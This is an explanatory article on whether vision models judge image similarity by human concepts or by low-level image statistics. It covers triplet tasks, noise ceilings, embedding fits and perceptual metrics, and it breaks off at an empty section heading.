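# Testing whether models judge image similarity by human concepts or by low-level image statistics

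## Why agreement with people can mislead

Vision models are programs that classify, describe or compare images. To find out how far such a model organises the visual world as people do, researchers often compare its judgements of which images are alike with people's judgements. They work out the model's judgements from its internal numbers, and the share that match people's becomes a score. A model that registers only colour, outline and texture would score well, because photographs of the same kind of thing tend to share those properties. Yet many researchers read a high score as a sign that the model shares human concepts such as "dog" or "vehicle".

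Take three photographs: two brown dogs, each standing on grass, and a red truck on a grey road. Asked for the odd one out, a person picks the truck. So does a very crude calculation. A digital photograph is a grid of dots, or pixels, and the computer stores each dot as three numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. To compare photographs A and B, a program can lay one over the other, take the difference between the two numbers at every position p, drop the minus signs and add everything up:

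d(A, B) = Σ |A_p − B_p|

The sum is smallest for the two dogs because brown lies over brown and green over green. The program therefore picks the truck as the odd one out, even though it has no information about dogs or trucks.

Suppose we must choose which of two images is more like a face seen from the front, pale and oval against a dark wall. One shows another face, turned to the side and lit in blue. The other shows a straw hat, which is also pale and oval against a dark wall. Most people would presumably choose the face, but the hat is closer by the pixel sum. Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat*, built a set of triplets in which likeness of appearance and likeness of kind could conflict in this way. The triplet task has an odd-one-out form, as with the dogs and the truck, and a match-to-root form, as with the face and the hat,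 where the first face is the "root". A conflict triplet is one in which judging by appearance and judging by kind lead to different answers.

Such conflicts occur among ordinary photographs. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe an easy case with a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and models both pick the cake as the odd one out. With a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models tested pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to background colour and texture.

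### Networks, layers and embeddings

Most current vision models are neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. The first layer receives the pixels as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, combines the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights come from training. In its classic form, a program feeds the network a large number of labelled photographs and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the last layer's output comes closer to the right label. VGG-16, a network that appears throughout this literature, was trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

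According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a network's early layers learn to respond to small striped patterns, in practice edges at particular angles, and they predict activity in the first visual area of the primate brain well. Intermediate layers best match a brain area that responds to complex curves. The top layers predict the responses of cells in inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

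An image's embedding at a given layer is the list of numbers the network computes for it at that layer, so one photograph has many embeddings in one network. An embedding is like a position on a map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two. In Lampinen and Greff's example, two sheep lie close together on a useful map, and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. A model "chooses" the odd one out in a triplet only in the sense that a researcher measures which two of the three embeddings are most alike and picks the remaining image.

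An early layer will probably match the pixel sum on the dogs and the truck, and also on the hat, since the hat repeats the first face's outline and shading. A late layer's result for the hat is much harder to predict. The layer may separate faces from hats because that distinction was useful in training, or it may still retain enough information about colour and outline to rank the hat first.

### Two kinds of similarity

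Low-level similarity is likeness in pixels, colour, edges, texture or coarse layout. High-level similarity is likeness in object category or meaning. "Low" and "high" refer to the order of processing in the brain or in a network, not to quality. Experimenters need to state how they measure either kind of similarity, because even at the low level, two images may be close by the pixel sum and far apart in texture.

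Shape is hard to classify as either a human concept or a low-level image statistic. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) lists it with colour and texture among the low-level features that accompany category, and the outline of an object on a plain background is easy to compute from pixels. But the paper also allows for more abstract forms of shape, such as being long and bar-like rather than compact, which stay the same under changes that would make a comparison of outlines fail. The distinction doesn't matter for the face and the hat, but in harder cases the meaning of a result about "shape" can depend on which kind the experimenter controlled.

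When low-level and high-level similarity vary together, each is a confound for the other, meaning that either could produce the same result. For example, a wine taster might reliably sort expensive bottles from cheap ones when the expensive ones all come in heavier glass. The taster could be judging by weight, so this success is not evidence about their palate unless the wines are poured into identical bottles.

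### Why kind and appearance go together

Part of the explanation is that, for many words, the things the word covers share a visible property. *REFRESH*, a paper on how people weigh properties such as shape and colour, gives the example of bowls and pencils, which vary widely in colour or material but much less in shape. Gold and wood have a characteristic colour but come in many shapes, while crayons keep the same shape and material but vary in colour. A program that detects the shared property will therefore identify the things the word covers.

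Low-level statistics also vary with the category of a whole scene. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) note in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* that forests are full of vertical edges, while beaches are open and have a prominent horizon. A program that only counted vertical edges could therefore separate many forests from many beaches. The paper also cites an earlier brain-imaging experiment that tried to compare the contributions of a scene's fineness of detail, apparent distance and meaning. All three accounted for the same portion of the variation in brain responses, so more scanning with photographs like those would not have shown which property the brain was responding to.

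Photographers add to the overlap between human concepts and low-level image statistics because they photograph cows in fields and boats on water. The background then becomes a clue to the object, even though it is not part of the object.

Seoul National University's *Lecture 2. First Approaches for Image Classification* includes a standard classroom exercise that shows how much plain pixels reveal about an image's category. The exercise uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories such as aeroplane, automobile and bird. For each of 10,000 test images, a program finds the closest of the other 50,000 by the pixel sum given above and copies its label. The copied label is right 38.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people. This is far too inaccurate for recognising objects. In one of the lecture's examples, the nearest match to a horse's head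 is a red car, apparently because both have a black background. But the result is a serious confound, because a similarity measure that contains nothing about categories still finds the right one almost four times as often as chance.

The same overlap appears in triplets. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues took theirs from THINGS, a database of object photographs widely used in psychology and neuroscience. They found that when one of two images was closer to the root in a late layer of a network, it was much more likely than not to be closer in an early layer too. Triplets chosen without regard to this overlap will mostly resemble the dogs and the truck.

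### What a score leaves open

Suppose a test contains 100 triplets. In 90 of them, low-level and high-level similarity favour the same answer, and in the other 10, the conflict triplets, they favour different answers. Assume for simplicity that people always choose by high-level similarity. A model that uses only low-level similarity agrees with people on the 90 and disagrees on the 10, so it scores 90%. A second model uses high-level similarity but errs on one in ten triplets of each type, so it also scores 90%. On the conflict triplets, the first model agrees with people on none and the second agrees on 9. The overall scores don't show this difference because the first model's lead on the other triplets, 90 to 81, offsets it.

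In practice, most models probably draw on both kinds of similarity. Even so, as Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, a single agreement score measures the degree of alignment but doesn't show which properties produce it. A higher score doesn't help much, because 95% on triplets like the dogs and the truck is compatible with the same two explanations as 90%.

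People do not always judge similarity by the kind of thing an image shows. *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity* reports an experiment with "dead leaves" images, which are computer-generated patterns of overlapping shapes with no recognisable objects. Simple contrast statistics correlated with how similar people found the patterns, and people confused patterns whose statistics were nearly the same. This shows that human similarity judgements can follow image statistics, but not that people rely on contrast when they look at dogs, because the patterns contain little that people could judge by concept. A model and a person might therefore agree because both are responding to colour or contrast, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that either is using concepts.

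### Why the difference matters

Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what a model computes, and they now use agreement with human judgements as one of their tools. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how machine-learning researchers compare vision models with people to test whether the models learn human-like representations that generalise. More recently, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses people's odd-one-out choices as a benchmark for 162 models, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes growing interest in bringing networks closer to human judgement.

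Some researchers explicitly infer human-like concepts from models' choices. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million triplet judgements from language models and from multimodal models, which can take images as well as text. From these they derived descriptions of 1,854 objects along 66 dimensions. The dimensions made sense to human readers, and Du and colleagues concluded that the models develop "human-like conceptual representations of objects". They also compared the models' descriptions with brain activity to support this conclusion, and they grant that the representations are not identical to human ones. A language model that receives only words has no image statistics to use. But when a model receives photographs, image statistics it shares with people could help to produce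 both a good match with their judgements and interpretable dimensions, such as "green", which would group many vegetables.

If a model's concepts are really summaries of appearance, they will fail when different kinds of things look alike or things of the same kind look different. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard image classifier placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. Someone who gave that model a photograph of a lizard as an example of "animal" and asked for more animals could easily get fruit. *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (Quanta Magazine, 2019) describes a more artificial case, in which researchers filled the outline of a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People called the result a cat, but four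 image classifiers leaned towards "elephant". Judging by shape and judging by texture lead to the same labels on everyday photographs of cats and elephants, so those photographs would not have revealed the difference.

None of this proves that agreement is usually shallow. Zeman and colleagues suspected that networks exploit shape when they seem to recognize categories. Using images that separated the two, they found category information in the final layers that shape could not explain. The suspicion therefore needs to be tested in each case, by checking whether a model still agrees with people when low-level similarity no longer predicts the answer.

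Low-level similarity can stop predicting the right image in two ways. In a conflict triplet, it points to the wrong image. Across a larger set of triplets, it may point to the right image about as often as to the wrong one. Either works as a test, but only of the low-level measure that the experimenter computed. The straw hat is closer to the first face in pixels than the second face is, but the second face may be closer in texture, since both faces have skin and hair. A model that picks the second face is therefore not relying on pixel similarity, but it may be relying on skin texture.

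## How the triplet task measures similarity

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive properties such as brightness, colour and weight. People find it easier to compare things than to rate them consistently with numbers, so psychophysicists often ask for comparisons, as in the triplet task. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier uses of the task by Fukuzawa and colleagues (1988), who studied colour concepts in pure alexia, a loss of the ability to read, and by Robilotto and Zaidi (2004), who studied how well people identify the lightness of real objects.

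The triplet task avoids a problem with rating scales, which is that people use them differently. Suppose two people rate how alike pairs of images are, from 1 to 7. The first gives a dog and a wolf 5, and a dog and a truck 2. The second, who rates more generously, gives 7 and 4. They agree about which pair is more alike, but the second person rates the dog and the truck almost as highly as the first rates the dog and the wolf. Averaging their ratings would mix differences between images with differences between raters. If they saw all three images together, both would presumably pick the truck as the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that raters must judge how similar two images are, whereas the triplet task only requires people to judge which pair is most similar.

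The third image also supplies a context. People will keep the dog and the wolf together when the third image is a truck, but perhaps not when it is a second dog. One answer therefore reveals little about a pair. Researchers show the pair with many different third images and count how often people keep it together:

similarity(i, j) = trials in which people kept i and j together / trials that included i and j

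Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) computed the similarity of objects in photographs and drawings this way in *From photos to sketches*. A value of 1 means that people always rejected the third image, whatever it was.

### Two forms of the task

In the odd-one-out form, the chooser has to compare all three pairs of images. In the match-to-root form, the chooser compares only the two pairs that include the root, so the similarity between the other two images doesn't affect the choice.

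If someone picks C as the odd one out from images A, B and C, then A and B are the closest pair, so B is the better match when A is the root, and A is the better match when B is the root. The choice doesn't show whether A or B is more like C. The inference assumes that A is as similar to B as B is to A, and that people judge a pair the same way in both forms of the task. The psychologist Amos Tversky disputed such assumptions in 1977, citing evidence that people's similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context.

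A root may also change what people look at. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), a paper on fitting embeddings to triplet choices, suggests in an appendix that people might pick out the root's most prominent feature and ask which candidate has more of it. With a face as the root, for example, they might look for eyes. In the odd-one-out form, a single feature is unlikely to settle all three comparisons, so people may have to weigh several. The paper doesn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat scores from the two forms as interchangeable.

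### How a model answers

Researchers usually obtain a vision model's answer without asking it anything, by finding the closest two of the three embeddings at a chosen layer. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The dot product x · y multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

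Real embeddings are long, but suppose a layer represents each image with just two numbers: (4, 1) for one dog, (6, 3) for another dog and (1, 4) for a truck. The dot product of the dogs is 27 and their lengths are about 4.12 and 6.71, so their cosine is about 0.98. The truck's cosine is about 0.47 with the first dog and 0.65 with the second. The dogs have the highest cosine, so the truck is the odd one out.

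In the match-to-root form, the researcher compares only the two similarities that involve the root. If the root were the truck, the second dog would be the better match.

The result depends partly on the researcher's choice of similarity measure and network layer. Mahner and colleagues used only the dot product, which grows with the lengths of the embeddings, so two images can count as similar partly because their embeddings contain large numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues preferred the cosine because it nearly always matched human judgments at least as well. For networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, they tried the last two layers and reported results from whichever matched human judgments better.

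Researchers must also decide whether to adjust the embeddings first. In linear probing, a program learns weights that stretch some directions in the embedding and shrink others, so that the model's choices match people's as often as possible. The researchers then test the weights on objects that the program has not used. A high score after probing shows that the embedding contains information that can reproduce human choices after a simple reweighting. It doesn't show that this information dominated the model's similarities beforehand. For instance, if a layer encodes both colour and category, its similarities may depend mostly on colour until the weights reduce colour's influence.

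Researchers can also put the question in words to vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, gave such models two images at a time and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 10. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, because a reply can depend on which image comes first. The cosine of two embeddings depends on neither the order of the images nor the wording of a question. A reply also depends on everything the model computes after encoding the images. The same model's embeddings and replies might therefore give different odd ones out, and neither result could be used to check the other.

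### From similarities to probabilities

People often disagree about a triplet, so a description of their choices should give a probability for each answer. The usual rule is the softmax. For images i, j and k, the probability that a person treats i and j as the closest pair is

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

where S_ij is the similarity of i and j, and exp(S) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power S. Suppose that A and B have similarity 2, A and C have similarity 1, and B and C have similarity 0. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Out of 100 people, about 67 should reject C, 24 should reject B and 9 should reject A.

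The probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities, so values of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The rule has no threshold above which two images count as "similar". Larger differences make the choices more decisive. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the rule can't give any answer a probability above about 0.79, even for a triplet on which everyone agrees. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the similarities by a temperature before applying the rule. With a temperature of 0.5, the similarities 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the highest probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The temperature doesn't change which pair is most similar, so the model's odd one out stays the same.

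### Accuracy and the noise ceiling

In much of this literature, the human choices come from the THINGS dataset. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 online workers. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, enlarged the collection to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. The images show 1,854 objects, one photograph each. Workers saw three images side by side and clicked on the odd one out, typically in under three seconds. The researchers discarded about 15% of the responses, for example because a worker had clicked too fast or too repetitively.

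The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets. Even the larger collection covers less than 0.5% of them, though each pair of objects appears about eight times on average. The researchers drew the triplets at random, which gave broad coverage but did not separate similarity in appearance from similarity in kind. Many triplets also contain three objects with no obvious connection, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car.

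Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model picks the same odd one out as a person did. Random guessing scores one third. "Accuracy" is slightly misleading, since a triplet need not have a correct answer. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, almost everyone will reject the candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra could divide people. A model that gives one fixed answer per triplet can't match everyone when people disagree, so its highest possible score is below 100%.

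To estimate this noise ceiling, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets and calculated the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each one. If 15 people reject the table, 7 the knife and 3 the candelabra, the share is 60%. A model that always gives the same answer to that triplet can therefore match at most 60% of the responses. The average share over the 1,000 triplets was 67.22%, so a model that scores 60% on THINGS is only about 7 percentage points below the estimated maximum.

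Hebart, Contier and colleagues point out that the estimate is slightly too high because it always uses the most common answer in the sample. If a large population were split evenly between three answers, the true ceiling for that triplet would be 33%, but in a sample of 25 people the leading answer would average more than 40% by chance. The estimate is at least stable, since two later samples from THINGS gave ceilings of 68.74% and 67.67%.

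Much of the disagreement between people seems to come from lasting differences between them rather than from noise. Hebart, Contier and colleagues showed some people the same triplets twice, at least 16 trials apart, and found a ceiling of 86.34% within a person, compared with about 68% between people. Memory of the first answer may have raised the within-person figure. The choices of a model at the usual ceiling would match the majority's on every triplet but still often differ from any particular person's.

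Some human reference values are not ceilings, because a model can exceed them without being better than people at anything. For example, Wang and colleagues report the chance that two randomly chosen people agree, which is the sum of the squared shares of people making each choice. For the table, knife and candelabra split above, this is 0.60² + 0.28² + 0.12², or about 45%, but a model that picked the table would agree with 60% of people.

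### Turning choices into an embedding

Since nobody can collect a billion choices, researchers fit an embedding to the choices they have, rather than taking one from a layer of a network, and use it to predict the remaining choices. A program assigns each object a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until the softmax rule reproduces people's choices as well as possible.

Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced the best-known method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. In the later version of the THINGS analysis, the program starts by giving each object 90 random numbers between 0 and 1. For every triplet in the training data, it takes the dot products of the three pairs and turns them into probabilities. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce

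−Σ log p(pair that the person kept) + λ Σ (all the numbers in the embedding)

The first term penalises the program for giving a low probability to the choices people made. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.67 adds about 0.4 to the total, and one with a predicted probability of 0.09 adds about 2.4. The second term adds a penalty for every number above zero, and λ scales that penalty. As a result, most objects end up with values near zero on most dimensions.

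The numbers can't be negative, so a dimension can only add to the similarity of two objects. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret. If dogs, wolves and horses score high on one dimension and almost everything else scores near zero, a person looking at the top-scoring photographs can label the dimension "animal". After the fit, Hebart, Contier and colleagues deleted the dimensions on which every object scored below 0.1. They repeated the procedure from 72 random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions.

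VICE, short for Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings, uses the same choice rule but gives each object an average value and a margin of uncertainty on every dimension. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values confidently above zero. On the 1.46 million choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that VICE predicted 63.8% of new choices correctly and SPoSE predicted 63.7%. VICE needed fewer dimensions, about 44 on average instead of 52, and reproduced them more reliably. It was also more accurate with small samples. When the researchers trained both methods on 5% of the data, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better.

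These embeddings predict human choices nearly as well as the noise ceiling allows, but they don't establish how many properties people use. The method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) predicted 63.97% of new choices for the larger THINGS collection with 35 dimensions, while SPoSE predicted 64.12% with 66. The fit also doesn't show whether people chose by appearance or by meaning, because the program receives only the identities of the three objects and the choice, not the photographs. If people tend to keep leaves, grass and cucumbers together, the program can create a dimension for them without any information about whether people grouped them because they are green or because they are plants.

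### Comparing whole similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures agreement differently, by correlating two similarity matrices for the same images, one from people and one from the model. Four images form six pairs, so researchers correlate six human values with six model values. A high correlation means that pairs people judge similar also tend to be close in the model.

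The human similarity values can come from triplet choices or from another task. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues took theirs from experiments in which people arranged images on a screen, placing similar ones close together. One of these experiments had 20 participants and 118 photographs, which make 6,903 pairs. The researchers compared the matrices by rank correlation, so the on-screen distances and the model's similarities didn't need to share a scale.

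Odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair ranks as most similar within each triplet. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares pairs that can't appear in the same triplet, such as whether a dog and a wolf are more alike than a cup and a bowl. However, RSA needs a similarity value for every pair, and it is no better at separating similarity in appearance from similarity in kind.

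### What the question and the context change

In the THINGS experiments, workers were told to focus on the object, but not what would make it the odd one out. This instruction might have led them to disregard backgrounds that a network would still process. Mahner and colleagues checked this with 300 random triplets, collecting 80 responses to each from people told to focus on the object and 80 more from other people told to focus on the entire image. Answers correlated about as well between the two groups (0.872) as within the object group (0.874), so the instruction made no detectable difference. That is reassuring for the THINGS data, but random triplets may contain few cases where the objects suggest one answer and the backgrounds another, which are the cases where the instruction would matter.

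Other experimenters have let participants decide on each trial what "odd" means. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues gave them no strategy. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues told participants, with examples, that they could base their choices on semantic or perceptual features.

Experimenters can also tell participants which kind of similarity to judge. In *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres*, one group of 21 people chose the image that looked different and another 21 chose the one that was conceptually different. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) used three criteria in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. They told separate groups of students to judge 190 objects from THINGS by appearance, by concept or by where things are found together.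 One training example showed a parrot, a chick and a tractor. Students judging by concept should pair the chick with the parrot because both are birds, and those judging by location should pair it with the tractor because both belong on a farm.

The resulting similarity matrices differed enough to explain different parts of the brain's response. Kim and colleagues compared them with electrical recordings from people who simply watched the images. The appearance matrix began to explain the recordings about 108 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the concept matrix at 160 to 184 milliseconds, even after the researchers removed what the other matrices explained. But changing the question doesn't change the answer to every triplet. Most people asked to judge by appearance would probably still pair the parrot with the chick, so this triplet couldn't separate appearance from concept.

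Context can change the criterion without any instruction. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, from April 2026, gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can go with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures contain an animal. When a picture of a deer was the anchor, people rejected the canoe. In a standard model, the similarity of the dog and the cart is fixed. The paper's model uses the anchor's embedding to reweight the other embeddings before it compares them, so an animal anchor can increase the weight of animal features. This gave a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 15% over a similar model without the anchor, for example from 59.5% to 68.5% of choices.

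The gain probably overstates how much an incidental picture influences people. In the original experiment, participants saw a central image, the anchor, surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers combined the two chosen images with one rejected image to form each triplet, and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. The "correct" answer was therefore the image least like the anchor, so a model without the anchor lacked information that people had used. The conversion also assumes that two images resembling the anchor resemble each other. The paper acknowledges that the original task did not require this.

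Wang and colleagues ask people to judge similarity on one named aspect at a time, such as colour, pose, lighting or background. An image can be the odd one out in colour but belong to the closest pair in pose. Their data set, from July 2026, contains about a million votes on 24,342 triplets of computer-generated images, with five people judging each triplet on each of several aspects. Two established similarity measures, which give one overall score regardless of aspect, matched people's judgments 46.2% and 50.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing vision-language model in the test, reached 58.4%, while two people agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. The researchers' own model, trained on the new data, came within 2.8 percentage points of the rate of agreement between people.

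Even when a question precisely names one aspect of an image, a model may also use others. Wang and colleagues asked their trained model to compare images by the number of objects, with two ducks as the reference. It gave other pairs of ducks higher scores than pairs of different things, so the kind of object affected a judgement that should have depended only on number.

### Why a choice doesn't reveal its reason

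Each trial in the THINGS data records which three objects a person saw and which one they chose as the odd one out. Someone who rejects a truck because it isn't an animal and someone who rejects it because it is red produce the same record. For a network, the cosine similarity of two late-layer embeddings likewise combines everything the layer encodes about colour, outline and category into one number. More trials of the same kind make each similarity estimate more precise, but they cannot separate two reasons that consistently lead to the same choice.

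To tell whether similarity judgments rely on human concepts or low-level image statistics, an experimenter has to change either the question or the images. Changing the question works for people and for models that accept text, but it shows what they can do on request, not which criterion they would use unprompted. A network that takes only images can't receive the question, so the experimenter has to choose images that separate the two criteria.

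## How low-level and high-level similarity are computed

Experimenters need separate numerical measures of how alike two images look and how alike they are in meaning to choose images that separate appearance from kind. Researchers compute both in many ways, so a triplet may be a conflict triplet by one measure and not by another.

### Pixels

The pixel sum is the most literal measure. Image researchers more often average the squared differences, which gives large differences extra weight. They report the result on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Both measures compare each position only with the same position in the other image. If a photograph of a zebra moves sideways by the width of one stripe, black falls on white across much of the animal, and the two copies count as very different. Blur, by contrast, changes an image's appearance a great deal but its pixel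 values only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, tested pixel error on TID2013, a collection of photographs with 24 kinds of damage, such as noise or heavy compression. When two damaged copies had equal PSNR, a score calculated from pixel error, pixel error correctly predicted people's preference 51.1% of the time. A result near 50% is hard to avoid in such pairs. But the researchers' own measure correctly predicted the preference 79.9% of the time, so people's preferences reflected something that pixel error doesn't measure.

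### Hand-designed descriptors

Before neural networks became standard, researchers wrote fixed procedures, called descriptors, for summarising an image. One of them, GIST, summarises a whole scene by dividing the image into a coarse grid, usually four by four, and measuring how strongly each cell contains stripes of various widths and angles. Two beach photos with horizons at about the same height get similar GIST values, and a small boat in one of them barely changes them.

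The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides an image into small cells and counts the edge directions in each, so it keeps an object's outline and loses most of its colour. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) finds distinctive points, such as corners, and describes the edges around each one relative to the point's size and orientation, so the description stays much the same when the object is larger or rotated. To compare whole images, researchers often sort these points into types and count each type. The counts ignore position, so a face with its eyes and mouth rearranged would have nearly the same counts as the original.

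None of these methods uses information about categories, yet they can fit human judgements better than some neural networks do. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, asked people to rate the similarity of photographs within six sets, such as animals, fruits and furniture. Networks trained to classify photographs predicted the ratings best. HOG and SIFT combined did worse than these networks but better than BiGAN, a network trained to generate images.

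### Layers of a network

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input and calculates how strongly each patch matches each grid. Five pooling steps in between halve the height and width by keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two block. In a fully connected layer, every number depends on the whole image. The last layer, FC3, outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class.

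CORnet-S imitates, on a smaller scale, the primate brain's pathway for recognising objects. Its four blocks are named after successive areas on that pathway: V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferotemporal cortex). Unlike VGG-16, it has feedback connections, and it classifies ImageNet photographs accurately for a model of its size.

Early layers give a low-level measure of similarity and late layers a high-level one, but depth alone doesn't show which layers to use for each. Some researchers use brain recordings to decide. Neural predictivity is how well a layer's responses to images predict a brain area's recorded responses to the same images. Researchers usually fit weights on some of the images to predict one recorded cell's response from the layer's responses, then use those weights to predict the cell's responses to the remaining images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded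 responses, adjusted for noise in the recording. Brain-Score is a public collection of such tests, so researchers can compare many layers on the same recordings.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used Brain-Score to compare layers of VGG-16 and CORnet-S with the visual areas V2 and IT. VGG-16's third pooling layer, Pool3, predicted V2 better than CORnet-S's V2 block did. CORnet-S's IT block predicted IT better than VGG-16's last fully connected layer, FC3, did. VGG-16's first fully connected layer also predicted IT better than FC3, so the deepest layer isn't necessarily the best match for the highest visual area.

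These pairings are loose. The V2 recordings are of responses to 9,000 texture images, so Pool3's score for V2 doesn't show that Pool3 and V2 respond alike to photographs of objects. The fitted weights can also rely on a small part of a layer, whereas the similarity of two embeddings usually depends on the whole layer. So a layer could predict V2 well even if information about object parts affects which images it places close together.

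Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used pool3 as their low-level layer when selecting triplets, but it is far from pixel-level. It comes after seven convolutions and three rounds of pooling, and each of its values depends on a patch of 44 by 44 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A patch this size can contain fur, a curved rim or, in a small portrait, an eye.

Controlling for Pool3 similarity therefore tests something different from controlling for pixel similarity. A model that still agrees with people after a control for pixels may be matching fur with fur. That explanation is less likely if Pool3 similarity doesn't predict the answer either. However, Pool3 may already contain some of the information that distinguishes dogs from trucks, so this stricter control could make a model, or a person, appear to rely less on category than they do.

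### Perceptual metrics and the middle level

A perceptual metric is a formula meant to give the difference between two images as people perceive it. An older example, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Zhang and colleagues built a newer one, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), from the layers of networks such as VGG-16. Its formula is

d(A, B) = Σ_l mean_p |w_l ⊙ (a_lp − b_lp)|²

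At each position p in each chosen layer l, a program scales the two images' vectors, a and b, to length 1. It subtracts one from the other, multiplies each entry by a weight from w (the ⊙ sign), squares the entries and adds them up. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers. The VGG version has 1,472 weights, which the researchers fitted to human choices without changing the network.

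The choices came from match-to-root triplets, in which people saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and picked which of two distorted copies was closer to it. The researchers kept the patches small to limit the influence of meaning. Even before any fitting, three networks trained on ImageNet agreed with 67.0% to 68.9% of the choices. Pixel distance agreed with 63.2%, SSIM with 63.1% and a typical person with 73.9%. Guessing scores 50%, so pixel distance covered about 55% of the gap between guessing and a typical person, and the best network covered about 79%.

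LPIPS is much less useful for comparing different objects. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) reports that LPIPS distances tracked human similarity judgements in every category tested, but only weakly. LPIPS also includes late convolutional layers of a network trained to name objects, so it isn't purely low-level.

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that metrics based on pixels and patches miss an image's layout, the pose of its objects and its meaning. They generated triplets of synthetic images that differed in these and other properties, such as perspective, foreground colour and number of items, and asked people which of two images was more like the third. They then adjusted existing networks to reproduce the answers. The resulting metric, also called DreamSim, depends heavily on foreground objects and meaning but also on colour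 and layout, according to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, a thesis on the same work.

Fu and colleagues call these properties mid-level, a term with no settled boundaries. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for gloss, which people judged in computer-generated images with varying light and surface shape. Other researchers place DreamSim or its data at one end of the scale or the other. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses DreamSim to measure high-level, semantic similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) includes DreamSim's human judgements among its tests of alignment, which it divides into coarse, semantic similarity and fine, "lower-level visual similarity". If a model's choices stay the same after controlling for DreamSim, the result could therefore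 mean quite different things, depending on how much semantic information the control removed.

### Labels, words and ratings of meaning

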